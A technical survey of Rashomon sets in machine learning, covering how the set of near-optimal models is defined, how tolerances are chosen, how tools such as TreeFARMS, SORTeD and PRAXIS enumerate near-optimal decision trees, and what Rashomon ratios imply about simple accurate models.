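# The geometry of the Rashomon set: measuring the family of near-optimal models and testing explanations across it

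## What a Rashomon set is and the choices that fix it

In machine learning, a Rashomon set is the set of all models in a chosen class whose loss, a score of prediction error, is within a chosen tolerance of the loss of a reference model, usually the best one available. On many problems the set is large. Its members predict about equally well, but they may use different variables, give different answers about the same person, or reach the same answer by different internal steps. If an analyst trains and explains one model, how far the explanation applies to the rest of the set depends partly on the set's geometry, which includes its size, the directions in which it stretches, and whether it forms one piece.

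### Models, losses and landscapes

A model is a function from an input (a defendant's age and record, or an image) to a prediction. The model class, written F, is the set of functions the analyst is willing to consider, such as every decision tree with at most four levels of questions, or every function that a neural network of a fixed architecture can compute. A loss function scores a prediction against the right answer, with lower scores for better predictions. The usual loss for numbers is squared error, and the simplest loss for labels is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The training loss is the average loss over the examples used in fitting, and the true risk is the average loss over the whole population behind those examples. Nobody has the whole population, so people estimate the true risk on examples they held back from fitting.

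Most models have parameters, adjustable numbers that determine what the function does. Their number ranges from a few coefficients in a linear formula to billions of weights in some neural networks. Every setting of the parameters is a point in parameter space. The loss landscape is the surface whose height at each point is the loss there, so good models lie in its valleys. The gradient is the list of slopes at a point, one per parameter. Training usually works by repeatedly computing the gradient and taking a small step downhill.

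At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero in every direction, but the curvature can differ between directions. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue h of each is the curvature along it, so a step of length t from the minimum in that direction raises the loss by about ½ht². A direction is called flat when h is close to zero, because a step along it can be long without noticeably changing the loss.

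A point in function space is an input-output function, regardless of which parameters produced it. Many parameter settings can produce the same function, so a large region of parameter space may correspond to a single point in function space.

### From Breiman's effect to a definition

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, borrowed the title for the observation that a class of functions often contains many different equations with "about the same minimum error rate". In linear regression, for example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from 30 candidates, and generally many of them come within 1.0% of the lowest residual sum of squares. Breiman wrote out three such formulas. Only one variable appears in more than one of them,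 with a coefficient of −0.6 in one formula and −13.2 in another. He also reported training a small neural network 100 times on three-dimensional data, from new random weights each time, and finding 32 distinct minima with about equal test error.

Breiman aimed this argument at statisticians who infer nature's mechanism from a single well-fitting model. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts it but also concludes, more optimistically, that if there are many good models, some are likely to be simple enough to understand.

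Breiman described an effect and did not define a set. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave a definition that later work mostly follows or adapts:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_ref) + ε }

Here L is the loss, f_ref is the reference model and ε is the tolerance. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose loss is at most L(f_ref) + ε. These models may form several disconnected regions. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) point out in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* that the set can include models from several separate minima, and that it is also meaningful for discrete classes such as decision trees, where the loss has no slope.

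Suppose a linear formula predicts an outcome from two variables, x1 and x2, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.99 between them. Let the best coefficients be 0.5 and 0.5, let the best mean squared error be 1, and set ε at 0.01, which is Breiman's one per cent. The Hessian of this loss has eigenvalues 3.98 and 0.02. The larger one corresponds to raising both coefficients together, which increases the loss steeply. Coefficients of 0.6 and 0.6 raise it by about 0.04, so that formula is outside the Rashomon set. The smaller one corresponds to raising one coefficient while lowering the other by the same amount, which changes the loss very little. The formula with coefficients 1 and 0, which ignores x2, raises the loss by only 0.005, so it is in the set, as is the formula with coefficients 0 and 1, which ignores x1. The set is an ellipse about fourteen times as long as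 it is wide.

### What the formula leaves open

**The model class.** Every statement about a Rashomon set is relative to the model class F. Semenova and colleagues allow F to be as narrow as trees of one fixed depth or as wide as a mixture of linear functions, polynomials and step functions. Widening F can remove members from the set as well as add them. If the reference is the best model in F, a wider class usually has a lower best loss, which lowers the cut-off and excludes some old members. Suppose the best tree of depth three errs on 20% of cases and the tolerance is two percentage points, so the cut-off is 22%. If F is widened to include deeper trees, the best of which errs on 17%, the cut-off falls to 19% and excludes every tree of depth three.

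Narrowing the model class F can make an infeasible computation feasible. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) studies image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned prototypes. It freezes all the layers before the last, which reduces the problem to the Rashomon set of multiclass logistic regression, a linear classifier. It then approximates that set with a second-order expansion of the loss. The narrower class excludes networks with different earlier layers, and so with different learned features.

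**The loss.** Semenova and colleagues build the set from training loss. Fisher and colleagues define one set from expected population loss and a counterpart from sample loss. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) observes that researchers tend to tailor the definition to the purpose of the study. The choice of loss matters a great deal for a network large enough to fit its training data perfectly, because models that generalise well and models that generalise badly can all have zero training loss, and only held-out data distinguishes them.

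Accuracy, the share of right labels, is the score most users care about, but it changes only when some example's predicted label changes. It is therefore piecewise constant in the model's parameters, and its Hessian is zero or undefined. Work on curvature needs a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers most. A tolerance in cross-entropy is not equivalent to a tolerance in accuracy, because two classifiers that predict identical labels can differ widely in cross-entropy if one of them is overconfident.

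Some authors require several scores at once. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026), a benchmark of software that selects models automatically, intersects the sets that different metrics produce. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, put two models in the same set if they differ by no more than a stated threshold on every metric. This pairwise wording has a catch. Model A can be within the threshold of B, and B within the threshold of C, while A and C are twice as far apart, so a fixed baseline model is still necessary to say which models are in. (They do use one when they define the finite version of their set.)

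The loss can also measure agreement with another model rather than with the truth. Fisher and colleagues wanted to know how much COMPAS, a proprietary score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, depends on race and sex. They had the scores but no access to the model, so they studied all the models in a flexible class that predicted the scores well. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS. This conclusion assumes, as they acknowledge, that at least one well-performing model in their class relies on those variables as much as COMPAS does. Someone trying to explain a particular neural network could use the same method to study simpler models that reproduce its outputs.

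**The form of the threshold.** The formula above adds a fixed amount to the reference loss. Breiman's 1.0% is a percentage of the lowest loss, so the permitted excess shrinks as the fit improves and is zero when the lowest loss is zero. A third form uses no reference model and sets a ceiling η on the loss, admitting every f with L(f) ≤ η. Semenova and colleagues call the result an anchored Rashomon set, and *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) uses it as the basic definition. The same ceiling can admit nearly the whole class on an easy problem and no models on a hard one. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) warns that a low tolerance could leave the set empty, but that can happen only with a ceiling, because when the tolerance is added to the loss of a model in F, that model is always in the set.

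**The reference model.** Fisher and colleagues want the reference model specified in advance, and suggest a rule already in use, such as a hospital's flowchart for judging the severity of injuries. Semenova and colleagues typically use the model with the lowest training loss. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the network with the lowest validation error from a group with different random starts. Any gap between the reference and the true optimum adds to the tolerance. If the reference is 0.02 worse than the best model in the class and ε is 0.01, the set includes models up to 0.03 worse than the best. A computer can find the best small tree, but nobody knows the lowest achievable loss for neural networks, and replacing the reference with a better network found later would shrink the set.

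*Data as a Lever* (2025) defines the Rashomon set as a collection of parameter vectors, which counts the same function many times. Parikh (2026) gives the standard example in *Why are there many equally good models?* Reordering the k units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged, so there are k! equivalent settings, or more than three million for ten units. Rescaling weights between layers has a similar effect. Coupkova and Boutin (2024), in *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, address the same problem for classifiers with a single straight boundary. Multiplying all of such a classifier's coefficients by a positive number doesn't change it, so they represent each classifier as a point on a sphere to count it only once.

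A coarser count looks only at prediction patterns, the lists of labels that models give to a particular dataset, and treats models with the same list as one. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) counts this way and finds that the number of near-optimal patterns grows exponentially with the number of data points. This count suits questions about who gets which decision but is wrong for questions about explanations, since two models can agree on every label while using different variables. Whichever count an author uses, the Rashomon ratio, which is the share of the model class that the set fills, also requires a weighting of the class, and Coupkova and Boutin call that choice largely arbitrary.

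### Justifying a tolerance

One defensible basis for ε is sampling error, because there is no ground for preferring a model with slightly lower loss if the data are insufficient to distinguish it from another. The relevant quantity is the standard error of the difference between two models, which is reduced when both are tested on the same cases because they share most of the sampling error. A classifier that errs on 20% of 1,000 test cases has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, but if two yes-or-no classifiers with equal error rates disagree on 5% of those cases, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.7 points. A tolerance of one or two points, based on the first figure, would therefore be too large. More formally, *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) proves that widening the cut-off by a term that depends on the sample size lets the set computed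 from data recover the population set with a stated probability.

The tolerance can also be based on how much performance the user is willing to give up. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) calls the choice of tolerance application dependent. A tolerance in units of loss has to be converted to a measure such as accuracy before anyone can judge it. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice* reports that its ε of 0.03 corresponds to about 1.5% in accuracy, which it treats as small enough to keep every model in the set competitive.

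Some papers choose ε by how well the resulting set performs. In *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025), where the members vote as a committee, test accuracy rises until ε reaches 0.016 and then falls. *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (2026) also reports that an intermediate tolerance works best, because too small a tolerance excludes models that really differ and too large a one lets in noise. Usefulness stays within five per cent of its peak for tolerances from 0.02 to 0.15. These results are good reasons for choosing a committee but not for trusting an explanation, because the tolerance that gives the best vote has no particular connection with the tolerance at which models become distinguishable.

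An arbitrary tolerance does most harm when somebody is testing a claim. Raising ε never removes a member, so the range of explanations in the set can only widen, and an analyst can pick a small ε to help a claim survive or a large one to help it fail. Even a small ε can leave a large share of cases on which some member contradicts the baseline, as Hsu and Calmon note. A large ε fills the set with its worst members. For prediction patterns, *Be Intentional About Fairness!* predicts that typical members will use up the entire tolerance as the dataset grows, so a model picked at random will be near the cut-off. A partial remedy is to report the critical tolerance, which is the smallest ε at which some model in the set contradicts the claim. Readers can then compare it with the sampling error and with the extra loss they can accept.

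### Two meanings of "empirical Rashomon set"

Fisher and colleagues, Semenova and colleagues, and Coupkova and Boutin use "empirical" to describe the loss. Their empirical Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose loss on the training sample is low enough, and it may be infinite. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* also uses the term for a set drawn from the whole class, but defines it by error on test data.

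Others use the phrase for a finite list of trained models. Heilmann and colleagues define it as a subset of m models, which they say people usually collect by retraining from new random starts and discarding models that miss the threshold. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) draws its empirical set from pools of 100 trained networks. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) selects its set from trained forecasting models by validation error and measures their disagreement on separate test forecasts, so that the same data are never used for both.

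Lists of good models are a practical substitute for the complete Rashomon set. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) names sparse decision trees and linear models as cases where the complete set can be computed, but its own experiments use a collection of good models from several learning algorithms. Such a list is more clearly called a "sampled set". If no model in a complete set contradicts an explanation, that proves no near-optimal model in the class does. With a sampled set, the same result means only that nobody has found a counterexample yet. The size of a sampled set also depends on how many models somebody chose to train.

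### Where the multiplicity comes from

Parikh, in what is still a working manuscript, sorts the causes into statistical, structural and procedural.

Statistical multiplicity comes from small and noisy samples, on which models that differ in true risk can perform about equally well. Rudin also describes an indirect effect of noise. It makes the loss vary more from sample to sample, so models generalise worse. The user then chooses a simpler class, in which a larger fraction of the models is near the best. More data reduces statistical multiplicity, and according to Parikh, it vanishes in the limit if the class contains the process that generated the data.

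Structural multiplicity remains no matter how much data of the same type is collected. It can arise because the loss function has several equally low minima, or because an unmeasured variable leaves several explanations that agree exactly with everything observable. Econometricians call the latter partial identification, and Parikh treats it as a Rashomon set in the population with a tolerance of zero. New kinds of measurement, experiments or further assumptions can reduce this multiplicity.

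Procedural multiplicity comes from the modeller's choices: random starting weights, early stopping, greedy search algorithms, and restrictions that exclude the true model and leave many similar approximations to it. Better optimisers or broader model classes could in principle remove it, but more data would not.

The scheme needs two qualifications once ε is fixed. First, the set in the formula does not vanish as data accumulates, even in the statistical case. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.99, the sliver in the example above stays the same length at any sample size, though more data justifies using a smaller ε. (If the correlation were exactly 1, the sliver would be infinitely long and the problem would be structural.) Second, membership depends on loss alone, so an optimiser's failings affect only which members it finds. The members it misses still count in full for a claim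 about what the data support, but a model that no training run reaches counts for little in a forecast of what next week's retraining will produce.

There is some direct evidence that explanations from different models agree more when the models have more training data. Poiret and colleagues took five public datasets, kept the three best-scoring model configurations on each, and compared their explanations as the training sample grew. The explanations varied a lot below 128 examples and gradually converged above that. However, three tuned models are a small sample of a Rashomon set, so other models in the set could still give different explanations.

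### Explanations, and why shape matters

"Explanation" covers several kinds of claim:

- Feature importance is how much a model's accuracy depends on a variable. Fisher and colleagues divide the loss with the variable scrambled by the ordinary loss, so that 1 means no reliance and 2 means that the loss doubles.
- An attribution divides one prediction among the features of the input; SHAP, a widely used method, does it with Shapley values, a rule for sharing out credit.
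- A counterfactual is a change to the input, usually the smallest, that would alter the prediction, such as the extra income that would turn a refused loan into an approved one.
- An account of internal mechanism identifies parts of a network and the computation they carry out.

Any of these explanations can be correct about the model it came from. But a reader can safely take it as a fact about the problem, or expect it to hold for the next model trained on the same data, only if it holds across the whole Rashomon set. The size of the set is a poor guide to whether it does. Apicella and colleagues found that larger sampled sets did not necessarily have more disagreement in predictions or less agreement between attributions.

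The two-variable example shows why. A model contradicts the claim that x1 raises the prediction if its coefficient on x1 is zero or less. The lowest-loss model of this kind has coefficients of 0 and 0.995, and its loss is only 0.005 above the best, so the claim fails at a tolerance of half of one per cent. The claim that x1 and x2 together raise the prediction, meaning that their coefficients add up to more than zero, holds in every permitted model until the tolerance reaches 0.995, when the permitted loss has almost doubled. Both claims are about the same trained model and the same set, but the second is two hundred times as robust. This is because a model can contradict the first by moving almost entirely along the flat direction of the loss, but has to climb the steep direction to contradict the second.

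## Counting the near-optimal models in small model classes

For a few finite model classes, a computer can find every member of the Rashomon set, whereas sampling can miss some. Researchers have taken this furthest with sparse decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to each case until the case reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction, and a sparse tree has few leaves.

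Such a class is small only by comparison with neural networks. A tree is either a single leaf or a question about one of p features followed by two subtrees that draw on the other p − 1. If the data settle the label in each leaf, the number of trees with at most d levels of questions is

N_d(p) = 1 + p × N_{d−1}(p − 1)², with N_0 = 1.

With 20 features and four levels, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible decision trees. A program that lists the near-optimal ones has to rule out almost all the rest without evaluating them individually.

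### How TreeFARMS lists every near-optimal tree

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, produced the first complete lists for real data, using a program called TreeFARMS. It gives each tree t an objective value:

Obj(t) = share of training cases that t gets wrong + λ × number of leaves.

The objective adds a penalty of λ for each leaf. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct at least one per cent of the cases to avoid raising the objective. The Rashomon set contains every tree whose objective is at most (1 + ε) times the best one. So ε here is a fraction of the best objective, and a tree can exceed the limit by having too many leaves or making too many errors.

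An existing optimiser, GOSDT, first finds the best objective, which fixes the cut-off. TreeFARMS then works through partial trees, in which some leaves are final and others may still split. For each one it calculates a lower bound on the objective of anything that could grow from it:

- It adds the errors in the final leaves to the price of the leaves so far. Neither can fall as the tree grows.
- It adds the unavoidable errors in the unfinished leaves. If two cases have identical features but different labels, every tree gets one of them wrong.
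- It checks whether the price of one more leaf would take the total over the cut-off. If so, the tree may qualify as it stands but no extension of it can.

Suppose there are 1,000 cases, λ is 0.01, the best objective is 0.20 and ε is 0.10, so the cut-off is 0.22. A partial tree has five leaves, and its finished leaves misclassify 150 cases, so its objective is at least 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. If the unfinished leaves contain 15 unavoidable errors, this bound rises to 0.215 and the tree may still qualify. Adding a leaf would raise the bound to 0.225, so the program can skip every larger tree that extends this one. With 25 unavoidable errors, the bound for the five-leaf tree would itself be 0.225, and the program could discard that tree too.

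These bounds never remove a near-optimal tree, so the list is complete. (GOSDT has two other bounds that are safe when looking for the single best tree but could remove near-optimal ones. TreeFARMS switches them off.)

Storage is a separate problem, since there can be far more trees than distinct objective values. TreeFARMS groups subtrees that cover the same cases and have the same objective. In an example from Xin and colleagues, the left half of a split has five possible subtrees in three groups, and the right half has three in two groups. That makes 15 combinations, but the program checks only six sums. One sum, which corresponds to a single tree, exceeds the cut-off, so 14 trees remain. The program also stores the number of trees in each group, which lets it draw trees uniformly at random without listing them all. This matters for COMPAS, a set of defendants' records used here to predict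 arrest within two years, because its Rashomon set has about 10¹² trees when λ is 0.005 and the tolerance is 15%.

### How large the sets are

Each count below is the run time reported by Xin and colleagues multiplied by the number of trees found per second. The penalty is 0.01 and the tolerance is 10%, except for Car Evaluation, where the penalty is 0.005, and Congressional Voting, where the tolerance is 15%.

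| Data set | Cases | Yes-or-no features | Run time (seconds) | Trees in the set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Congressional Voting | 435 | 32 | 17 | 1 |
| Car Evaluation | 1,728 | 15 | 208 | 21,000 |
| FICO (loan defaults) | 10,459 | 17 | 3,842 | 81,000 |
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 12 | 3 | 265,000 |
| Bar (coupon use) | 1,913 | 15 | 267 | 5 million |
| Monk2 | 169 | 11 | 46 | 106 million |
| Expensive Restaurant (coupon use) | 1,417 | 15 | 316 | 440 million |

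Neither the number of cases nor the number of features predicts the size of the set. The set for Congressional Voting contains only one tree because a proportional tolerance can be very small on an easy problem. If the best objective is 0.06, a 15% tolerance is 0.009, which is less than the penalty for one leaf.

The lists also show that retraining finds only a small part of the set. Xin and colleagues gave four other methods the same running time as TreeFARMS. On COMPAS, random forests, which grow many trees on random resamples of the data, found about 200 of the 265,000 near-optimal trees. On Monk2, running GOSDT repeatedly on resampled data found about 14 of the 106 million. Most of the trees these methods produced were not near-optimal. A set built by resampling and retraining may therefore be a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of the Rashomon set.

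The "complete" list can include several trees that compute the same function, and it covers only the features supplied to the program. For example, splitting on A and then B gives the same four groups of cases as splitting on B and then A, but the list includes both trees. (TreeFARMS does skip splits whose two leaves make the same prediction.) For the five coupon data sets with 15 features, Xin and colleagues kept the features that mattered most to a set of boosted trees, so no listed tree can use the ones they dropped.

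### Lists in order, and lists that are almost complete

TreeFARMS users must choose the tolerance before seeing how many trees it admits. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by producing the trees in order, from best objective to worst. The program keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a split. The best tree for that split combines the best left subtree with the best right one. The second-best tree replaces one of these with the next subtree in its list, so the program calculates both options, outputs the better one and keeps the other in a queue. If the objectives in the left list start 0.10, 0.40 and those in the right list start 0.10, 0.32, the first tree has an objective of 0.20 and the second 0.42, while the combination with an objective of 0.50 stays in the queue.

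If the user stops the program early, the trees found so far are the best ones, so they form a Rashomon set with a smaller tolerance, except that trees tied with the last one may be missing. A user testing an explanation can stop at the first tree that contradicts it, because that tree gives the critical tolerance exactly.

On 30 benchmark data sets, Arslan and colleagues found that SORTeD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS for sets of up to a million trees. Part of the speedup comes from computing the bottom two levels of a tree from counts of how often pairs of features occur together, instead of splitting the data again. SORTeD isn't always faster, as the later tests in the table below show.

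Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, give up the guarantee of completeness for speed. To judge a split, their program PRAXIS uses a fast method to build one good tree on each side. If the two trees' objectives add up to more than the cut-off, PRAXIS drops the split. TreeFARMS compares the cut-off with a lower bound on the objective, whereas PRAXIS compares it with what the fast method achieved, which may not be the best possible. Suppose the cut-off allows 100 errors, leaving leaf penalties aside, and the fast method makes 60 on one side and 45 on the other. PRAXIS drops the split even if the best subtrees would make only 55 and 44. It can therefore miss near-optimal trees, but every tree it returns is within the cut-off.

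Heile and colleagues timed all three programs with a penalty of 0.02, a tolerance of 3% and at most five levels, and stopped any run that needed more than 90 hours or 200 GB of memory.

| Data set | Cases | Features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 s | 7 s | 0.09 s |
| Taxi | 1,224,158 | 27 | 12.5 s | 365 s | 1.2 s |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 553 s | 683 s | 0.8 s |
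| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | did not finish | 34 hours | 35 s |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | did not finish | did not finish | 40 min |

The share of trees PRAXIS recovers can be measured only on data sets where an exact program finished, so it is unknown for data sets like Higgs. On 22 data sets where one finished, each resampled five times, PRAXIS recovered on average between 98.4% and 100% of the trees. It recovered every tree on 20 of the 22 with the penalty at 0.02, and on 14 with the penalty at 0.005.

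Heile and colleagues argue that results based on the recovered trees are unlikely to change if the missing trees are added. That is reasonable for averages over the set, but less safe for a claim about every near-optimal tree, which one missing tree can refute. The missing trees are also not a random selection. PRAXIS misses trees where the fast method does badly, for example where a feature becomes useful only after another question further down, and these may be the trees that use unusual variables. A larger cut-off reduces the risk, and Heile and colleagues prove that a large enough one removes it, but the size needed depends on the fast method's worst shortfall, which is unknown without the exact answer.

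### What the lists show about structure

To see how varied the trees are, Xin and colleagues took the Rashomon set for Monk2 with a penalty of 0.025 and a tolerance of 20%. They kept the best tree for each combination of features and drew a two-dimensional map of these trees for each of three measures of distance: the number of edits that turn one tree into the other, the number of cases on which two trees disagree, and the number of features that only one of them uses. The trees' first question varied on all three maps, and when distance meant edits, the ten best trees were in different parts of the map.

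This is one small data set, and a flat map distorts distances. Monk2 is also an artificial problem whose hidden rule treats six attributes alike (a case is positive if exactly two of them have their first value), so we would expect many first questions to work about equally well. In the Bar data, by contrast, the same two features, both about how often a person goes to bars, are the most important in all the near-optimal trees. Arslan and colleagues also found that on 26 of 29 data sets the five most important features were much the same in the best 100 trees as in the best 10,000. So trees can differ a lot in layout while relying on much the same variables.

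A list of near-optimal trees can also show how much the set changes when the data change. Xin and colleagues prove that after removing a share q of the cases, the best tree for the remaining cases is in the original Rashomon set as long as ε is at least 2q divided by the best objective. With a best objective of 0.20, this guarantee requires a tolerance of at least 10% when 1% of the cases are removed. They removed various groups of this size from four data sets, and trees that did well on the full data usually did well on the reduced data too, although the best tree sometimes changed.

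Changing the loss can have a larger effect. On one data set where most cases had the same label, the best tree by the usual objective was a single leaf that gave every case that label. When Xin and colleagues ranked the same list of trees by balanced accuracy, which weights the two classes equally, a six-leaf tree came first.

### The Rashomon ratio

A count of near-optimal trees means little without the size of the class they come from. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) measures the set by its Rashomon ratio. In a finite class whose models all have equal weight, this is the number of near-optimal models divided by the total number of models. In an infinite class, it is a ratio of volumes, or more generally the probability that a model drawn from a stated distribution is near-optimal. Linear regression has an exact formula for the volume.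 A million near-optimal trees among the 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees counted earlier would give a ratio of about 10⁻¹³.

The pattern Rashomon ratio is the number of near-optimal prediction patterns divided by the number of patterns the whole class can produce. For example, a class of rules that approve everybody above some income can produce 101 patterns on a sample of 100 people with different incomes. Moving the cut-off past one person changes the number of errors by one, so with a tolerance of three percentage points, at least three patterns on each side of the best one are near-optimal (unless the best cut-off is close to either end of the range). Including the best one, at least seven of the 101 patterns are near-optimal, or about 7%. Computing this ratio doesn't require weighting the models, but the ratio changes with the sample.

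One can estimate an ordinary ratio by drawing m models at random and finding the share r that are near-optimal. The standard error is √(r(1 − r)/m). If 1,150 of 250,000 sampled models are near-optimal, the estimate is 0.46% with a standard error of 0.014 percentage points. The formula doesn't involve the size of the class, so the class can be infinite. Coupkova and Boutin prove guarantees of this kind for infinite classes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of an error larger than t is at most 2exp(−2mt²) for any class.

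An error of 0.01 percentage points is too large to be useful if the ratio itself is 10⁻¹³. Estimating a small ratio r to within about 10% of its value takes around 100/r draws, or 10¹⁵ in this case. If none of 250,000 draws is near-optimal, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the ratio is below about 3/250,000, or 0.0012%.

The usual remedy is importance sampling, which draws more often from the part of the class where good models are likely and then corrects for the oversampling. Semenova and colleagues used it on 38 data sets with full decision trees of depth seven. They chose the questions at random, labeled each leaf according to the training data, and counted a tree as near-optimal if its error was within five percentage points of the lowest that any of five algorithms achieved. The largest ratios were around 10⁻³⁷%, and the researchers described ratios of 10⁻⁴⁰% or less as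 small.

A full tree with seven levels has 128 leaves, and each leaf can have either of two labels, so the chance that random labels are all correct is 2⁻¹²⁸, or 2.9387 × 10⁻³⁷%. That is the ratio they report for a data set on credit cards. It implies that every tree they drew for that data set was near-optimal once its leaves had the right labels, and that the ratio is tiny only because of the labels. Dividing the other ratios by 2⁻¹²⁸ shows that about 75% of the trees they drew for Voting were near-optimal, 47% for data on mammograms and 0.03% for data on banknotes. The method also seems not to count near-optimal trees with a few wrong labels. A leaf that few or no cases reach can have either label with almost no effect on accuracy, so the true ratios are probably higher. Heile and colleagues quote the figure of 10⁻³⁷% to show that even large Rashomon sets are a minute part of the search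 space, but the figure is that small mostly because of how the method counts labels.

Voting, apparently the same congressional records, has one of the largest ratios in the random-sampling tests, but TreeFARMS found only one tree for it. For Monk2, TreeFARMS found 106 million trees, but none of the random trees was near-optimal. These results are compatible because the two methods define near-optimal differently. The random-sampling tests allow five percentage points of extra error and ignore tree size, while TreeFARMS allows a percentage increase in an objective that includes a penalty for each leaf. At a penalty of 0.01, a tree with 128 leaves would have an objective of at least 1.28, so no tree in the random sample could be on the TreeFARMS list.

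### Why a large set suggests a simple accurate model

Finding the best simple model is usually computationally hard, and people would be more willing to try if they knew a good one existed. Semenova and colleagues argue that a large Rashomon set makes it likely that a good simple model exists.

Their first argument treats a simple class F1 as a random selection from a complex class F2. If a share r of F2 is near-optimal, the chance that m models drawn at random are all outside the Rashomon set is at most (1 − r)^m. To have at least a 99% chance that one of them is inside, it is enough that r ≥ 1 − 0.01^(1/m). For 1,000 models this is about 0.46%, and for 100,000 models 0.0046%. (Semenova and colleagues give 0.53% for 1,000 models because they require 99% confidence in this step and a later one together.)

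Suppose the small class F1 contains a model whose true risk is within γ of the best in the large class F2. Then with 99% probability, the lowest training error in F1 is at most γ + √(ln 100/(2n)) above the best true risk in F2, where n is the number of training cases. For 1,000 cases, the second term is about 4.8 percentage points. How far the training error can fall below that risk is also limited, and the limit depends on the number of models in F1 but not on the size of F2. With 1,000 models in F1 and 1,000 training cases, the limit is 7.8 points. The user can therefore search only F1 and still learn roughly how well F2 could do.

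Real simple classes are not random selections, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the right label depends on whether an odd number of three yes-or-no features are "yes", and all eight combinations are equally common. A tree with two levels uses at most two of the features in any one case, so it is right half the time and is not near-optimal, however many deeper trees are. The argument also depends on the share of F2 with low true risk, which nobody can observe. The reported ratios, taken at face value, are about 36 orders of magnitude below the 0.46% required for 1,000 simple models. They easily exceed that threshold if one counts only trees whose leaves already have the right labels, but those trees form a different class.

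Their second argument assumes closeness instead of random selection, and uses the observable training loss. Suppose every near-optimal model has a simple model within a distance δ of it in function space, and that moving this distance changes the loss by at most Kδ. The packing number is the largest number of near-optimal models that are all more than 2δ apart. Balls of radius δ around these models don't overlap, and each contains a simple model, so there are at least as many simple models as balls. A larger Rashomon set has room for more balls. Each of these simple models also has a true risk close to its training loss, within a margin that depends on the complexity of F1, not F2.

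The simple model in a ball can have a loss up to Kδ higher than the model at the centre, so it is certain to be near-optimal only if the centre's loss is at least Kδ below the cut-off. Semenova and colleagues leave this margin out of their theorem. If every near-optimal model has a simple neighbour, as the theorem assumes, then so does the best model, and that neighbour is near-optimal whenever Kδ is within the tolerance. In that case, a simple, accurate model exists even if the Rashomon set is small. A large set offers more such models to choose from, which helps somebody who also wants a model to be fair or to use particular variables.

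On the data sets with the largest ratios, five algorithms ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees had training accuracies within about five percentage points of each other, and test accuracies close to those. Semenova and colleagues found no data set with a large ratio on which the algorithms differed a lot. But the algorithms also did about equally well on some data sets with tiny ratios, including the one on banknotes, so similar performance doesn't imply a large ratio. Semenova and colleagues still suggest running several algorithms as an easy check, because similar results may indicate a large Rashomon set. This is sensible advice, though if logistic regression or a single tree is among the algorithms that do well, the user already has a fairly simple accurate model and doesn't need the ratio.

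### The Rashomon curve

The ratio also changes as the class grows. In their 2019 preprint, Semenova and colleagues compared trees of increasing depth, and polynomials of increasing degree, by plotting the lowest training loss in each class against the Rashomon ratio. At first, a larger class lowers the loss while the ratio stays about the same or rises. After a certain point, the loss hardly improves and the ratio falls. The plot looked like the Greek letter Γ on all 52 data sets they tried, 38 for classification and 14 for regression. They propose choosing the class at the corner, where the loss is already low and the ratio is still high.

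This consistency is less surprising than it sounds, at least for trees. Each extra level doubles the number of leaves and so squares the number of ways to label them. If the leaves are labelled at random, the chance of getting every label right is 1 in 16 with two levels, 1 in 256 with three and 1 in 65,536 with four. Once extra depth no longer improves the loss, the ratio should fall sharply for this reason alone. The corner then marks the depth at which the training loss stops improving, which one can see without calculating a ratio. Semenova and colleagues say only that the corner is often a good choice.

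### Noise as a cause of large ratios

People often blame noisy data for large Rashomon sets. Semenova and colleagues prove that flipping each label at random with some probability below one half cannot shrink the set defined by true risk. They add that the set may not grow either, on the grounds that every model's error rises by the same amount, but the rise depends on the model. If labels flip with probability ρ, a model with error L ends up with error ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L, because some of its right answers become wrong and some wrong ones become right. Differences in error between models therefore shrink to 1 − 2ρ times their original size, so a fixed tolerance can admit more models. When 20% of labels flip, a tolerance of three percentage points admits every model that was within five points of the best on the clean data. The set stays the same only if no models were between three and five points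 from the best.

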